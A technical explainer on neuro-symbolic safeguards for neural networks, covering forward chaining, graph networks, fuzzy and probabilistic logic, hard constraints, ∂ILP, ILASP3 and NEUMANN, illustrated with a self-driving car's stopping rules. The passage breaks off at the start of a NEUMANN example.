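# Neuro-symbolic safeguards for neural networks: graph networks, differentiable logic programming and checkable constraints

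## Rules, graphs and constraints: the background

Neuro-symbolic safeguards tie a neural network to explicit rules, so that people can check part of its behaviour against a written requirement. A neural network computes its output from its input using a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets them by gradient descent, which measures the error (the loss) on a batch of examples and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Neural networks handle camera images, speech and other messy input well, but nobody can confirm by looking at the parameters that a requirement such as "stop at a red light" holds. Symbolic programs have rules that people can read and prove things about, but they need clean symbols as input rather than raw data such as the pixels from a camera.

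In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network usually turns raw input into symbols, and rules turn the symbols into a conclusion or a decision. Researchers have also built systems that learn the rules by gradient descent, and others that use rules to filter the actions a network proposes. Researchers use the word "guarantee" for all of these systems, but not always with the same meaning.

### Rules and forward chaining

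A car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians needs two rules:

```
stop ← red_light
stop ← pedestrian
```

Each line is a rule, or clause, with a head on the left and a body on the right. The arrow between them means "if". All conditions in a body must hold for the rule to apply, but when two rules have the same head, satisfying either body is enough. `red_light` and `pedestrian` are concepts, which are symbols whose truth values a network predicts from the camera image.

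On a street with several cars and several lights, the rules have to mention objects:

```
stop(C) ← in_lane(C, L), controls(S, L), red(S)
```

A traffic rule might say that car C must stop if C is in lane L, signal S controls L, and S is red. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) gives the standard definitions for the parts of such a rule. An atom is a predicate applied to terms, such as `red(S)`. Capital letters stand for variables, and an atom without variables, such as `in_lane(car1, lane2)`, is a ground atom. Terms may be constants or variables but may not contain function symbols. This restriction comes from Datalog, a logic programming language from the 1970s that is still used to query databases.

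Forward chaining is the procedure that draws conclusions from such rules. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule in every possible way, adds whatever is new, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Evans and Grefenstette work through a small program, in which `edge` can stand for a road from one junction to the next:

```
edge(a,b)   edge(b,c)   edge(c,a)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
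```

The first round collects the three roads. The second adds `connected(a,b)`, `connected(b,c)` and `connected(c,a)`, and the third adds the pairs that are two roads apart, such as `connected(a,c)`. The fourth connects every junction to itself, since the roads form a ring. The fifth adds nothing, so the run ends.

The inference had to end because two predicates with two places each, over three constants, allow only 18 ground atoms. A function symbol would remove this limit. For example, the rule `number(next(X)) ← number(X)` and the single fact `number(0)` produce `number(next(0))`, `number(next(next(0)))` and so on forever. A safeguard in a moving car needs its answer in milliseconds, so its inference must at least terminate.

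Rules of this kind contain no negation and can only add atoms. This matters for safety because no rule concludes that the car may drive; the car drives whenever forward chaining fails to reach `stop`. If a red light is missing from the facts, the car therefore acts as if the light were green.

In the examples so far, a person wrote the rules. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton named in 1990, is the task of learning rules from examples. The input is a set of background facts B, positive examples P and negative examples N, all of them ground atoms. A solution is a set of rules that, together with B, entails every atom in P and none in N. For the car, B could describe recorded scenes with facts like `red_light(scene1)`, `pedestrian(scene2)` and `tree(scene3)`. P would hold `stop(scene1)` and `stop(scene2)`, and N would hold `stop(scene3)`. The two stopping rules, with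 a variable for the scene, solve this problem. In a harder example from Evans and Grefenstette, the learner is given zero, the successor relation and lists of even and odd numbers, and has to invent a helper predicate for "two more than", which is not in the data.

ILP needs few examples and produces a program that a person can read and verify, although Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs full of invented predicates become hard to follow. It handles bad data poorly. A single pair of scenes with identical facts but opposite labels leaves the problem without a solution, because no set of rules fits both. Evans and Grefenstette tried to fix this with ∂ILP, their differentiable version of ILP.

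### Facts as a graph

Atoms with two arguments can be drawn with a dot for each object and a labelled arrow between two dots for each fact. `in_lane(car1, lane2)` becomes an arrow from `car1` to `lane2`. A collection of such facts is a knowledge graph. Real knowledge graphs have gaps, and much research tries to predict the missing arrows. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish two families of methods. Rule learners extract explicit rules from the graph and apply them. Embedding methods assign each object a list of numbers, called a vector, and train the vectors until the known facts score well. A low loss makes a predicted fact more likely but does not guarantee that it is true. A separate check can then reject predictions that break the graph's type rules, such as a car controlling a traffic light.

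A graph neural network runs on such a graph directly. Battaglia and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, put many earlier designs into one general form. Their graph has three parts: a set of nodes V, each with a vector v; a set of directed edges E, each with a vector e, a sender s and a receiver r; and one vector u for the graph as a whole. A single block of the network then computes:

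```
edges:   e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, v_r, v_s, u)                for every edge k
nodes:   v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ρ{e′ₖ arriving at i}, vᵢ, u)    for every node i
global:  u′  = φᵘ(ρ{all e′ₖ}, ρ{all v′ᵢ}, u)      once
```

The three φ are update functions, normally small neural networks with trainable parameters. Each ρ is an aggregation function, which reduces a set of any size to one vector and must give the same result in whatever order the elements come. Sums, means and maxima all qualify, and the three ρ can be different functions. Battaglia and colleagues illustrate the steps with balls joined by springs. The edge update computes the force in each spring, the aggregation adds up the forces on each ball, the node update gives the ball's new position and velocity, and the global update could give the total energy.

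A graph network needs much less training because it ignores the order of its inputs. An ordinary network that receives n planets as a list may, in the worst case, have to learn the same answer separately for each of the n! orderings. A graph network block also applies the same function φᵉ to every edge, so it can be trained on small graphs and run on large ones.

A graph network block closely resembles a round of forward chaining. Suppose the edge update copies the sender's value for `red`, the aggregation takes the maximum, and the node update stores the result. The block then carries out one round of the rule "mark a node if some neighbour is red", and a second block carries the mark one arrow further. On the street, the first block marks the lane that a red signal controls. The second can mark the car only if the graph also has a reversed copy of the `in_lane` arrow, from the lane to the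 car, because values travel only in the direction of the arrows. A trained graph network may compute this rule, or it may compute something that only agrees with the rule on the training data, because gradient descent sets the φ and nothing in the equations ties them to any rule.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

A network outputs a number such as 0.8 for `red_light`, rather than "true". If it also outputs 0.6 for `pedestrian`, the rules need a way to combine the two numbers. There are two common ways to do this, and they calculate different things.

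Fuzzy logic treats the numbers as degrees of truth and replaces "and" with a function called a t-norm. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists the conditions a t-norm must meet: the order and grouping of the inputs must not matter, the result must not fall when an input rises, and combining 1 with any value *a* must give *a*. Many functions meet these conditions, and each has a matching "or", obtained by negating the inputs and output of the "and".

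| Name | "and" | 0.8, 0.6 | "or" | 0.8, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | max(a, b) | 0.8 |
| Product | a·b | 0.48 | a + b − a·b | 0.92 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.4 | min(a + b, 1) | 1 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1. They give different results for values in between, and no traffic law specifies which one is right.

The choice also affects training. Suppose a network is trained to satisfy the rule "if `red_light` then `stop`", and it currently gives `red_light` a value of 0.8 and `stop` a value of 0.3. One common fuzzy implication, 1 − a + a·c, gives the rule a truth value of 0.44. Its derivative is 0.8 with respect to `stop` and −0.7 with respect to `red_light`. Gradient descent therefore pushes `stop` up and `red_light` down almost equally hard, which trains the network to miss the light. Van Krieken and colleagues report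 a strong imbalance between the gradients on the two sides of an implication, and they find that many operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for learning. Their largest gains came from mixtures of operators that no longer obey the usual logical laws, which is a drawback for anyone who chose fuzzy values for their logic.

The probabilistic reading leaves every statement simply true or false and treats 0.8 as the probability that it is true. If the two events are independent, the four possible situations have these probabilities:

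| `red_light` | `pedestrian` | Probability | `stop` follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | yes |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | no |

The probability of "red light or pedestrian" is the sum of the first three rows, 0.92. This procedure is called weighted model counting. A model of a formula is an assignment of true and false that makes the formula true. An "or" of two atoms has three models, as *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) explains. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes the same procedure for "burglary or earthquake". It evaluates the formula in ordinary logic for each situation, turns true into 1 and false into 0, multiplies that value by the situation's probability, and adds up the results.

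The product row of the fuzzy table also gave 0.92 only because the formula was very simple. "Red light and no red light" gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the fuzzy product, whereas its weighted model count is 0, the correct value for a contradiction. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) gives a less trivial example, the formula (a or b) and (not b or c), with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25 for a, b and c. It has four models, whose probabilities add up to 0.475. Calculating the two brackets separately and multiplying gives about 0.509, because this ignores that b occurs in both. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) suggests that probabilistic languages may be the more appropriate choice. On meaning alone that is hard to dispute, since the fuzzy method's 0.509 is not the probability of the formula or of anything else in particular.

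The computation grows quickly because each added atom doubles the number of situations, so two atoms make four and thirty make more than a billion. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Many systems therefore compile the formula once into a circuit, a graph of sums and products that they can evaluate in a single pass, though the circuit can become enormous.

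Independence is also an assumption, and Marra and colleagues stress that it is a modelling choice a designer can drop. It is plainly false for the car, since people tend to cross when the traffic has a red light. Without independence, we can conclude from 0.8 and 0.6 only that the probability of "or" lies between 0.8 and 1, and that of "and" between 0.4 and 0.6. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz rows of the fuzzy table are exactly these limits.

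### Soft and hard constraints

Besides deriving conclusions, a rule can restrict which outputs are acceptable. Suppose a network outputs three binary values, `red_light`, `pedestrian` and `stop`. The requirement "if red light or pedestrian, then stop" permits five of the eight possible assignments and forbids the three in which the car keeps going despite a red light or a pedestrian.

A soft constraint adds this requirement to the training loss. One version is the semantic loss, which *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) defines as the negative logarithm of the total probability of the permitted assignments. With outputs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, that total is 0.724 and the loss is 0.32. If training raises `stop` to 0.99, the loss drops to about 0.01. But the penalty acts only during training, so the network may still output a red light without a stop for the next image. *Multi-Label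 Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) points out that minimising a penalty does not guarantee that the constraints hold, and criticises researchers for mostly using constraints to improve their models while neglecting whether the outputs satisfied them.

A hard constraint is built into the system so that the output cannot violate it. For example, a final layer can set the probabilities of the three forbidden assignments to zero and rescale the other five to sum to 1. With the same outputs as before, this raises the probability of `stop` from 0.7 to 0.97.

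Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, showed that imposing hard constraints was computationally feasible but found that they performed no better than soft ones. They wanted better predictions from fewer labels, however, and two methods can predict equally well even if only one ensures that every output satisfies the constraints. More recently, *Casper* (2026) describes a stark trade-off between guarantees and scalability in existing methods and reports exact constraint satisfaction on sums of more than a thousand handwritten digits.

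Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties encourage compliance, but they allow a system to trade a violation for some other gain, and they don't guarantee compliance on future inputs. An explicit decision layer enforces compliance because it checks each proposed output against a formal specification and can repair or reject it. For an agent that acts in the world, such a layer is called a shield. Chiatti and colleagues instead describe a spectrum that runs from networks trained without any requirements, through soft and hard constraints and layers that assign zero probability to forbidden outputs, to networks with the requirement built into their architecture.

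Enforcement can still fail in a way that is easy to miss, because the output satisfies the constraint. If `red_light` stays at 0.8 and `pedestrian` at 0.6, but the network outputs only 0.05 for `stop`, the most probable of the five permitted assignments is "no red light, no pedestrian, no stop", with a probability of 60 per cent after rescaling. A layer that returns the most probable permitted assignment will then send the car through the junction and report a clear road. A designer can prevent this by fixing the concepts first and applying the constraint to `stop` alone, but the result then depends entirely on whether the concepts are right.

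### What a check can cover

A claim that a system satisfies its rules may be based on a check of the text of the learned rules, the output of the final layer, or the whole path from raw input to decision, and each check can reveal different faults.

Suppose an ILP system learned only `stop ← red_light`, because every pedestrian in the recordings crossed at a red light. A person who reads the program will quickly notice that it lacks a rule for pedestrians, but a final layer that enforces the program will not reveal the omission, since every output complies with the program.

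Now suppose the rules are complete, but the network sometimes outputs "drive" together with `red_light`. Reading the rules won't reveal this error, but a check on the final layer catches every case. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes the layers of one such system, PiShield, as guaranteeing that the constraints hold regardless of the input. This is possible because the guarantee concerns only how the outputs relate to one another.

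In fog, the network may give `red_light` a value of 0.1 when the light is red. The car then drives on, yet both checks pass because the rules are perfect and the output is consistent. To exclude this, a check has to cover the whole path from image to decision, with a requirement like "for every image of a red light within this range of fog and brightness, the decision is to stop". Such a requirement is by far the hardest to establish. Chiatti and colleagues note that verification of neural networks often relies on simplified assumptions or resource-intensive procedures, and nobody has an exact mathematical definition of "an image of a red light". In practice, verifiers tend to check only small changes to particular images.

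A guarantee that covers only part of the path depends on assumptions about the rest. For shields, Marra and colleagues name assumptions about perception and the environment. The detector has to be right about the light, and the brakes have to work as they do in the shield's model of the car. The specification must also capture what its author wanted, because even a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies both stopping rules. Finally, the symbols must carry their intended meaning. Training does not ensure this, since a network can satisfy every rule and fit every label with its concepts mixed up (a reasoning shortcut).

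According to Marra and colleagues, researchers do not yet know when guarantees on single components add up to a guarantee on the complete system. *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the report by Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen, says that a robotics working group at a November 2025 seminar asked for assurance in the design, through monitoring while the robot runs, and through measuring whether it completes its task. Where full certification is not achievable, Marra and colleagues suggest more modest claims, such as a bound on the probability of a violation or a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions. For the car, that could be a guarantee limited to dry roads and daylight, with a stated rate at which the detector misses red lights.

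## Learning readable rules by gradient descent: ∂ILP

An ILP system searches for a set of rules that fits every example. Evans and Grefenstette, at DeepMind, replaced the search with gradient descent. Their system, ∂ILP, writes out every rule that a template allows, attaches weights to the rules, and trains the weights until the rules reproduce the examples. It then prints the rules with high weights as an ordinary logic program. This would be attractive for a safeguard, because an engineer could train rules for when to stop on recorded scenes and then check them line by line before they go into a car.

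### Candidate rules and their weights

Evans and Grefenstette explain the first step with a small problem that amounts to learning the `connected` rules from the previous section. There are four junctions, with one-way roads from a to b, b to c and c to d. The learner receives the three `edge` facts, the six connected pairs as positive examples, and the other ten pairs as negative examples.

For each rule, the user writes a template that sets how many variables the body may have beyond those in the head, and whether the body may use predicates that ∂ILP is still learning. Every learned predicate gets exactly two rules, and every body has exactly two atoms. Invented helper predicates can make up for the lack of a third rule or a longer body. Predicates may have at most two arguments, which does restrict what ∂ILP can learn. Rules also may not mention individual objects such as `car1`, so ∂ILP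 can learn only general rules.

For `connected`, the first template allows no extra variables and only background predicates in the body. ∂ILP discards circular rules, duplicates, and rules whose body lacks a variable from the head, which leaves 8 candidates. The second template allows one extra variable and requires a learned predicate in the body, which leaves 58. The correct rules are among them:

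```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y), edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

The first one repeats its atom only to fill both places.

Earlier ILP systems had already used this kind of list. They gave each candidate an on/off switch and asked a solver for a setting of the switches that explains all the examples. A switch has no gradient, so ∂ILP uses weights instead. It stores one number W for each pair of a first and a second rule, here 8 × 58 = 464 numbers, and turns them into shares with a function called softmax:

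```
share of pair (j,k) = exp(W[j,k]) / sum of exp(W) over all pairs
```

The shares are positive and add up to 1. If all the numbers are equal, each pair has a share of about 0.2 per cent. If training raises the correct pair's number to 10 while the others stay at 0, its share rises to 98 per cent.

Giving each rule its own weight would require only 66 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first but reluctantly abandoned it because training got stuck on the harder tasks. When two rules for the same predicate had separate weights, the conclusions of one could overwrite those of the other.

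### One round of inference

Each candidate rule becomes a function that takes a value between 0 and 1 for every ground atom and returns new values for the atoms in its head. Evans and Grefenstette show the calculation for this rule:

```
r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
```

If `p` means that a bus runs from one place to another and `q` means the same for a train, then `r` means that a traveller can get from X to Y by bus and then train. There are two places, a and b. The current values are 1.0 for `p(a,a)`, 0.9 for `p(a,b)`, 0.1 for `q(a,a)`, 0.2 for `q(b,a)` and 0.8 for `q(b,b)`. All other values are 0. The function multiplies the two values in the body and then takes the maximum over the possible choices of Z:

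| Atom | Changing at Z = a | Changing at Z = b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r(a,a)` | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| `r(a,b)` | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| `r(b,a)` | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| `r(b,b)` | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

∂ILP uses the product for "and" because of its gradients. The Gödel version, the minimum, passes a gradient only to the smaller of the two values. The Łukasiewicz version passes none when the two values add up to less than 1, and in the paper's tests it failed on every run in five of the twenty tasks.

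A full step of ∂ILP applies all the candidates at once:

```
for every pair:   c = max(result of first rule, result of second rule)
for a predicate:  b = sum of share × c over all pairs
for every atom:   new value = a + b − a·b
```

In the last line, a is the atom's old value. The formula is the product version of "or", which keeps every value between 0 and 1. Evans and Grefenstette first used the maximum here too, but that obstructed the gradients. The user sets the number of steps in advance.

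When the input facts are uncertain, the last line can keep raising the value of a conclusion without any new evidence. Suppose the rule for `r` has all the weight. Then `r(a,a)` has the value 0.18 after one step, 0.33 after two and 0.86 after ten, because ∂ILP adds the same bus and train again in each step. Evans and Grefenstette interpret the values as probabilities, but if the four facts behind `r(a,a)` are independent, its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.26, however long the inference runs.

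Training compares the final value of each example atom with its label, 1 or 0. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A positive example with a value of 0.72 has a loss of 0.33, and one with a value of 0.18 has a loss of 1.71. Gradient descent then adjusts the pair weights, the only trainable parameters, for 6,000 steps.

### What ∂ILP learned

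Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, family trees and graphs. They trained it from 200 random starts per task and counted a start as successful if the result was almost free of error on facts that were not in the training data. Eleven tasks succeeded from every start. The rest varied widely:

| Task | Successful starts |
|---|---|
| Nodes that lie on a cycle | 100% |
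| Length of a list | 92.5% |
| Uncle | 70% |
| Nodes next to a red node | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, with a helper for "two more" | 48.5% |
| Multiples of five ("Buzz") | 14% |
| Multiples of three ("Fizz") | 10% |

(For Buzz, the text of the paper gives 30 per cent and the results table 14.)

Fizz shows best what readable rules are worth. The training data covered only the numbers 0 to 6 and the test only 7, 8 and 9. One successful start produced this program:

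```
target(X)  ← zero(X)
target(X)  ← target(Y), pred1(Y,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

`succ(X,Y)` means that Y comes directly after X, so the invented predicate `pred2` means "two more" and `pred1` means "three more". Zero is a target, and so is any number three above a target. This proves that the program is correct for every natural number, which testing it on three numbers could not do. Joel Grus, a programmer, trained an ordinary neural network on the numbers from 100 to 1,024, and it failed on the numbers below 100.

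Nine out of ten runs did not find this program. Evans and Grefenstette consider this harmless, because a user can train 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. If a tenth of all runs succeed, the chance that 100 in a row fail is about 1 in 38,000. But this method only works if the program with the lowest training loss has the right rules. That was true for Fizz, where the examples covered everything that mattered. For the recordings in which every pedestrian crossed at a red light, a program with no pedestrian rule also has a training loss of zero, so the user cannot rule it out by training more times and comparing losses.

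The paper also compares ∂ILP with Metagol, a conventional ILP system. ∂ILP solved all 20 tasks from at least some starts, while Metagol solved 17 within the 24-hour limit and ran into infinite loops on the other three. The comparison is rough because the two systems need different templates, and Metagol's contain more of the answer because they fix the position of every variable. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They tried going through all possible templates automatically, which worked but needed a large cluster of machines.

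### Mislabelled examples

Handling noisy data was a main reason for building ∂ILP. Evans and Grefenstette swapped the positive and negative labels on a fixed share of the examples in six tasks and kept those wrong labels throughout training. With 5 per cent of the labels wrong, the test error was still zero on all six tasks. With 10 per cent, it was zero on four, 0.005 on connectedness and 0.065 on the "son of" relation (the paper's text lists five perfect results, but its table shows four). With 20 per cent, the errors ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. The error rises gradually because a wrong label only adds to the loss.

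Some traditional ILP systems can also learn the intended rule when labels are wrong, although Evans and Grefenstette claimed that a single wrong label makes this impossible. Law, Russo and Broda (2018) set out to refute that claim in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* with ILASP3, which uses no neural network or gradients. It learns answer set programs, a richer kind of logic program that can express exceptions such as "birds fly unless they are abnormal".

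ILASP3 handles noise by giving each example a penalty. A program's score is its length plus the penalties of the examples it gets wrong, and ILASP3 finds a program with the lowest score. With a penalty of 10 per example, a program of length 3 that gets one example wrong scores 13 and beats a program of length 20 that fits everything. Two identical scenes with opposite labels no longer make the problem unsolvable, because every program gets one of them wrong and that example's penalty is added to its score.

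Law and colleagues obtained the original data for five of the six noise tasks. On most of them, ILASP3 and ∂ILP had about the same error with up to 40 per cent of labels wrong. Above 50 per cent, ILASP3's error was often close to 100 per cent, while ∂ILP's stayed much lower. But when most labels are wrong, the data describe the opposite relation, and ILASP3 correctly learned "greater than or equal to" when the target was "less than". Law and colleagues suspect that ∂ILP's error was lower because its templates could not express some of the opposites, not because it resists noise better. The results below 50 per cent also need caution, since the two systems searched different sets of rules.

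ILASP3 also handled larger data. It used descriptions of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments in a video to learn when two people start and stop meeting. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.84, against 0.79 for OLED, a system designed for this kind of task. ILASP3 took 576 seconds, compared with 107 for OLED. ILASP3's main weakness is similar to ∂ILP's, because it lists every permitted rule before it starts, which limits how many there can be.

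According to Law and colleagues, other noise-tolerant ILP systems date back to the 1990s. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026), which presents a rule learner that needs no templates, still cites Evans and Grefenstette for the claim that classical ILP is sensitive to noise. That claim is true only of systems that must fit every example. ILASP3 can learn rules from symbolic data with some wrong labels, as ∂ILP was built to do, without a network whose behaviour could differ from the printed rules.

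### Images and memory

Uncertain perception is a better argument for gradient descent. Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a network that reads handwritten digits. For a picture of a 2, the network might give `image(2)` a value of 0.8 and `image(4)` a value of 0.1, and ∂ILP uses these values as facts. In one task it saw two pictures and a label for whether the left digit was smaller than the right. It learned this program:

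```
target     ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X)   ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)
```

Here `pred2` is the "less than" relation, which ∂ILP invented from the successor facts. The researchers then removed some pairs of digits from training. A plain neural network that had seen 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, but never 2 with 4, had no way to work out the missing case. Its performance got worse as they removed more pairs. ∂ILP still worked well with 70 per cent of the pairs missing, although some training runs failed at every proportion removed.

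The digit reader was trained beforehand on labelled digits, and its parameters stayed fixed. Its accuracy was 98 per cent, so it read both pictures correctly about 96 per cent of the time, and no rule could improve on that. The researchers also specified that each picture shows exactly one digit. When training also had to find the link between pictures and symbols, it sometimes matched digits to the wrong symbols. Later work on raw input includes *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026), which concerns learners that receive pairs of successive states and have to find the rules that turn the first into the second.

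∂ILP's largest practical problem is memory. Before training, it builds a table for each rule that lists, for every ground atom, the pairs of atoms that could justify it. For the bus-and-train rule with two places, there are 13 atoms (including a dummy that is always false), two choices of Z for each atom and two entries per choice, which makes 52 entries. With 100 places, the three binary predicates give 30,001 atoms with 100 choices each, or about 6 million entries. Ten times as many places need about a thousand times as much space, so with 1,000 places a single rule needs about 6 billion entries. About two thirds of the table is padding, because the rule can derive only `r` atoms but the table also has rows for `p` and `q`.

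The intermediate results during training take up even more space. Evans and Grefenstette give their size as three times the number of atoms, times the number of objects, times the number of rule pairs. With 100 junctions, the `connected` problem has 20,001 atoms and 464 pairs, so it needs about 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. That is for one learned predicate on a small road network. The Fizz experiment had only seven objects, all of them numbers. ∂ILP excludes predicates with three arguments because they would multiply the number of atoms by the number of objects once more. Evans and Grefenstette did not test it on the standard large ILP datasets, and they name a chess problem and a robot-waiter problem that Metagol could solve but ∂ILP could not hold in memory. NEUMANN, a later system that runs logic programs as message passing on a graph, is partly a response to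 this memory problem.

### The printed program and the running program

With ∂ILP, "the learned program" could mean either the network with all its weights, which computes the answers, or the text that ∂ILP prints after training, which includes only rules with a probability above 0.1. Evans and Grefenstette call this threshold arbitrary. The paper reports test errors for the network, not for the text that a person reads.

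Suppose ∂ILP has learned a predicate `may_drive` and runs ten steps of inference. One pair of rules has a share of 0.92, and an engineer who reads it confirms that it never permits driving at a red light. Another pair, with the remaining 0.08, derives `may_drive(scene7)`, although scene 7 has a red light. The printout omits this pair because its share is below the threshold, but the network still applies it at every step. The value of `may_drive(scene7)` therefore rises from 0.08 after one step to 0.15 after two and 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.57, after ten. If the car drives whenever the value is above 0.5, it will run the red light, and the printout will not contain the rules responsible.

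Conversely, the printed program can derive an atom that the network rejects. A pair with a share of 0.11 appears in the printout, where its rules count as fully valid, but in a network with only three steps, an atom that depends on this pair reaches just 0.30.

The two programs agree when the input facts are all exactly 0 or 1 and one pair has the whole share for each learned predicate, so that the entropy of the shares is zero. Every step is then an ordinary round of forward chaining. Softmax always gives every pair a share above zero, but the shares of all but one can become negligible. If one of 464 weights is 20 higher than each of the others, the others together get less than a millionth of the total.

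Even then the network may stop too early. In the Fizz program, the number 3 becomes a target in the third step, 6 in the fourth, and so on, so a network with ten steps recognises multiples of 3 only up to 24. Evans and Grefenstette say that the learned rules work for numbers of any size. That is true of the printed program if it runs until nothing new appears, but not of a network with a fixed number of steps.

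"Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data" reports zero entropy for the tasks without errors, provided that training did not get stuck. So the printed program can be trusted on those tasks, apart from the step limit. The paper doesn't report the same for noisy data, but it mentions that in some tasks the rules were clearer with all labels wrong than with half of them wrong, because data with every label reversed again follow a simple rule. The printed program is therefore most likely to differ from the trained one on noisy data, where ∂ILP was supposed to improve on ILP.

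Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, demonstrated the same problem in Neural-LP, a prominent differentiable rule learner. The rules extracted from it can derive facts that the model does not predict and miss facts that it does predict. They changed the model to make both errors impossible, and its accuracy on several benchmarks stayed about the same. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, note that many extraction methods still have no formal guarantee of how the rules relate to the model, which they consider especially worrying in safety-critical uses.

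∂ILP attaches each weight to particular rules, so anyone can look up what a weight stands for. Other designs lack this direct link between weights and rules. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) presents a network for rules without variables and proves that some setting of its parameters reproduces forward chaining exactly for a large but limited number of rounds. In experiments, however, gradient descent ended far from that setting, apparently with the rules spread across many parameters, so proving that a network can represent a program does not guarantee that training will produce a readable one.

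### How much of ILP's safety is left

ILP has several properties that matter for safety and that neural networks mostly lack. ∂ILP keeps some of them:

| | Conventional ILP | Neural network | ∂ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a requirement | as a formula in the background knowledge | mostly as a penalty in the loss | background may contain only ground atoms |
| Limiting what it can learn | templates, permitted predicates, maximum length | mainly the choice of architecture | templates |
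| One wrong label | may change the whole program | usually little effect | usually little effect |
| Checking a requirement | automatic proof on the program text | proof about a large set of parameters | proof on the printout only |
| Correcting a fault | add or delete a rule | retrain, with side effects that are hard to foresee | edit the printout |

The differences between logic programs and networks are not always as large as they look. Checking a requirement is NP-hard for both, so the worst cases are intractable. In practice, though, checking a Datalog requirement is often easy. A theorem prover adds the negation of the requirement to the program and searches for a contradiction. Even a short program may take effort to understand. Another of ∂ILP's solutions for comparing two digits builds a "ladder" of numbers upwards from the left digit and tests whether the right digit is on it. The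 program is correct, but few people would see this at first glance.

There is good reason to doubt that hybrids can free ILP from its need for clean symbols, as intended, and still keep its advantages. In ∂ILP, a decision depends on the rules, their weights and the network that reads the digits, and a proof about the rules does not cover the weights or the network.

The weights are the smaller problem, because the user can discard them once gradient descent has found a program. The engineer tests the printout again as an ordinary logic program, proves what needs proving, and installs it without the network. The new test reveals anything lost in the conversion before the program is used on the road. Every entry in the right-hand column that mentions the printout then applies to the program that runs. But when the data are already symbols, ILASP3 offers the same result without the conversion,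 so discarding the weights preserves ∂ILP's safety but removes much of the reason to use it.

When the inputs are images, the system still needs the network that reads the digits or traffic lights, and no proof about the rules reduces that network's error rate. The rules do help to locate faults, because an engineer can see whether a wrong decision came from a misread digit or a wrong rule. This is useful for repairs but much weaker than verification.

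ILP could also help before anyone builds the final system. People often find it hard to write down a rule for safe behaviour but easy to label examples as safe or unsafe. An ILP system can turn these examples into candidate rules for an expert to correct, and the corrected rules can then constrain a neural network. The rule learner never runs in the car, so its speed and memory use matter much less.

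## Running logic programs as message passing: NEUMANN and later systems

∂ILP needs gigabytes of memory for a road network with 100 junctions, and it excludes function symbols, so its rules cannot describe lists. In *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023) tried to ease both limits with NEUMANN, a system that turns a logic program into a graph and does forward chaining by sending messages along the arrows.

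### The reasoning graph

NEUMANN's graph has a node for every ground atom and every ground clause (a rule with particular objects in place of its variables). Arrows lead from the atoms in a clause's body to the clause node, and from there to the atom in the clause's head. An atom such as `edge(a,b)` is therefore a node, whereas in a knowledge graph it would be an arrow. Function symbols would produce infinitely many atoms, so the user limits how deeply they can be nested.

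Each step of inference updates the clause nodes and then the atom nodes:

```
clause node:  c = or(old c, product of the atoms in its body)
atom node:    a = or(old a, or of weight × c over all clauses with this head)
```

All ground versions of a rule share that rule's weight. The "or" is a smooth maximum, γ · log(sum of exp(x/γ)), which approaches the true maximum as γ gets smaller.

Here is a program with three atoms, in which a queue forms if the light is red and the first car stops:

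```
0.9 : stop  ← red_light
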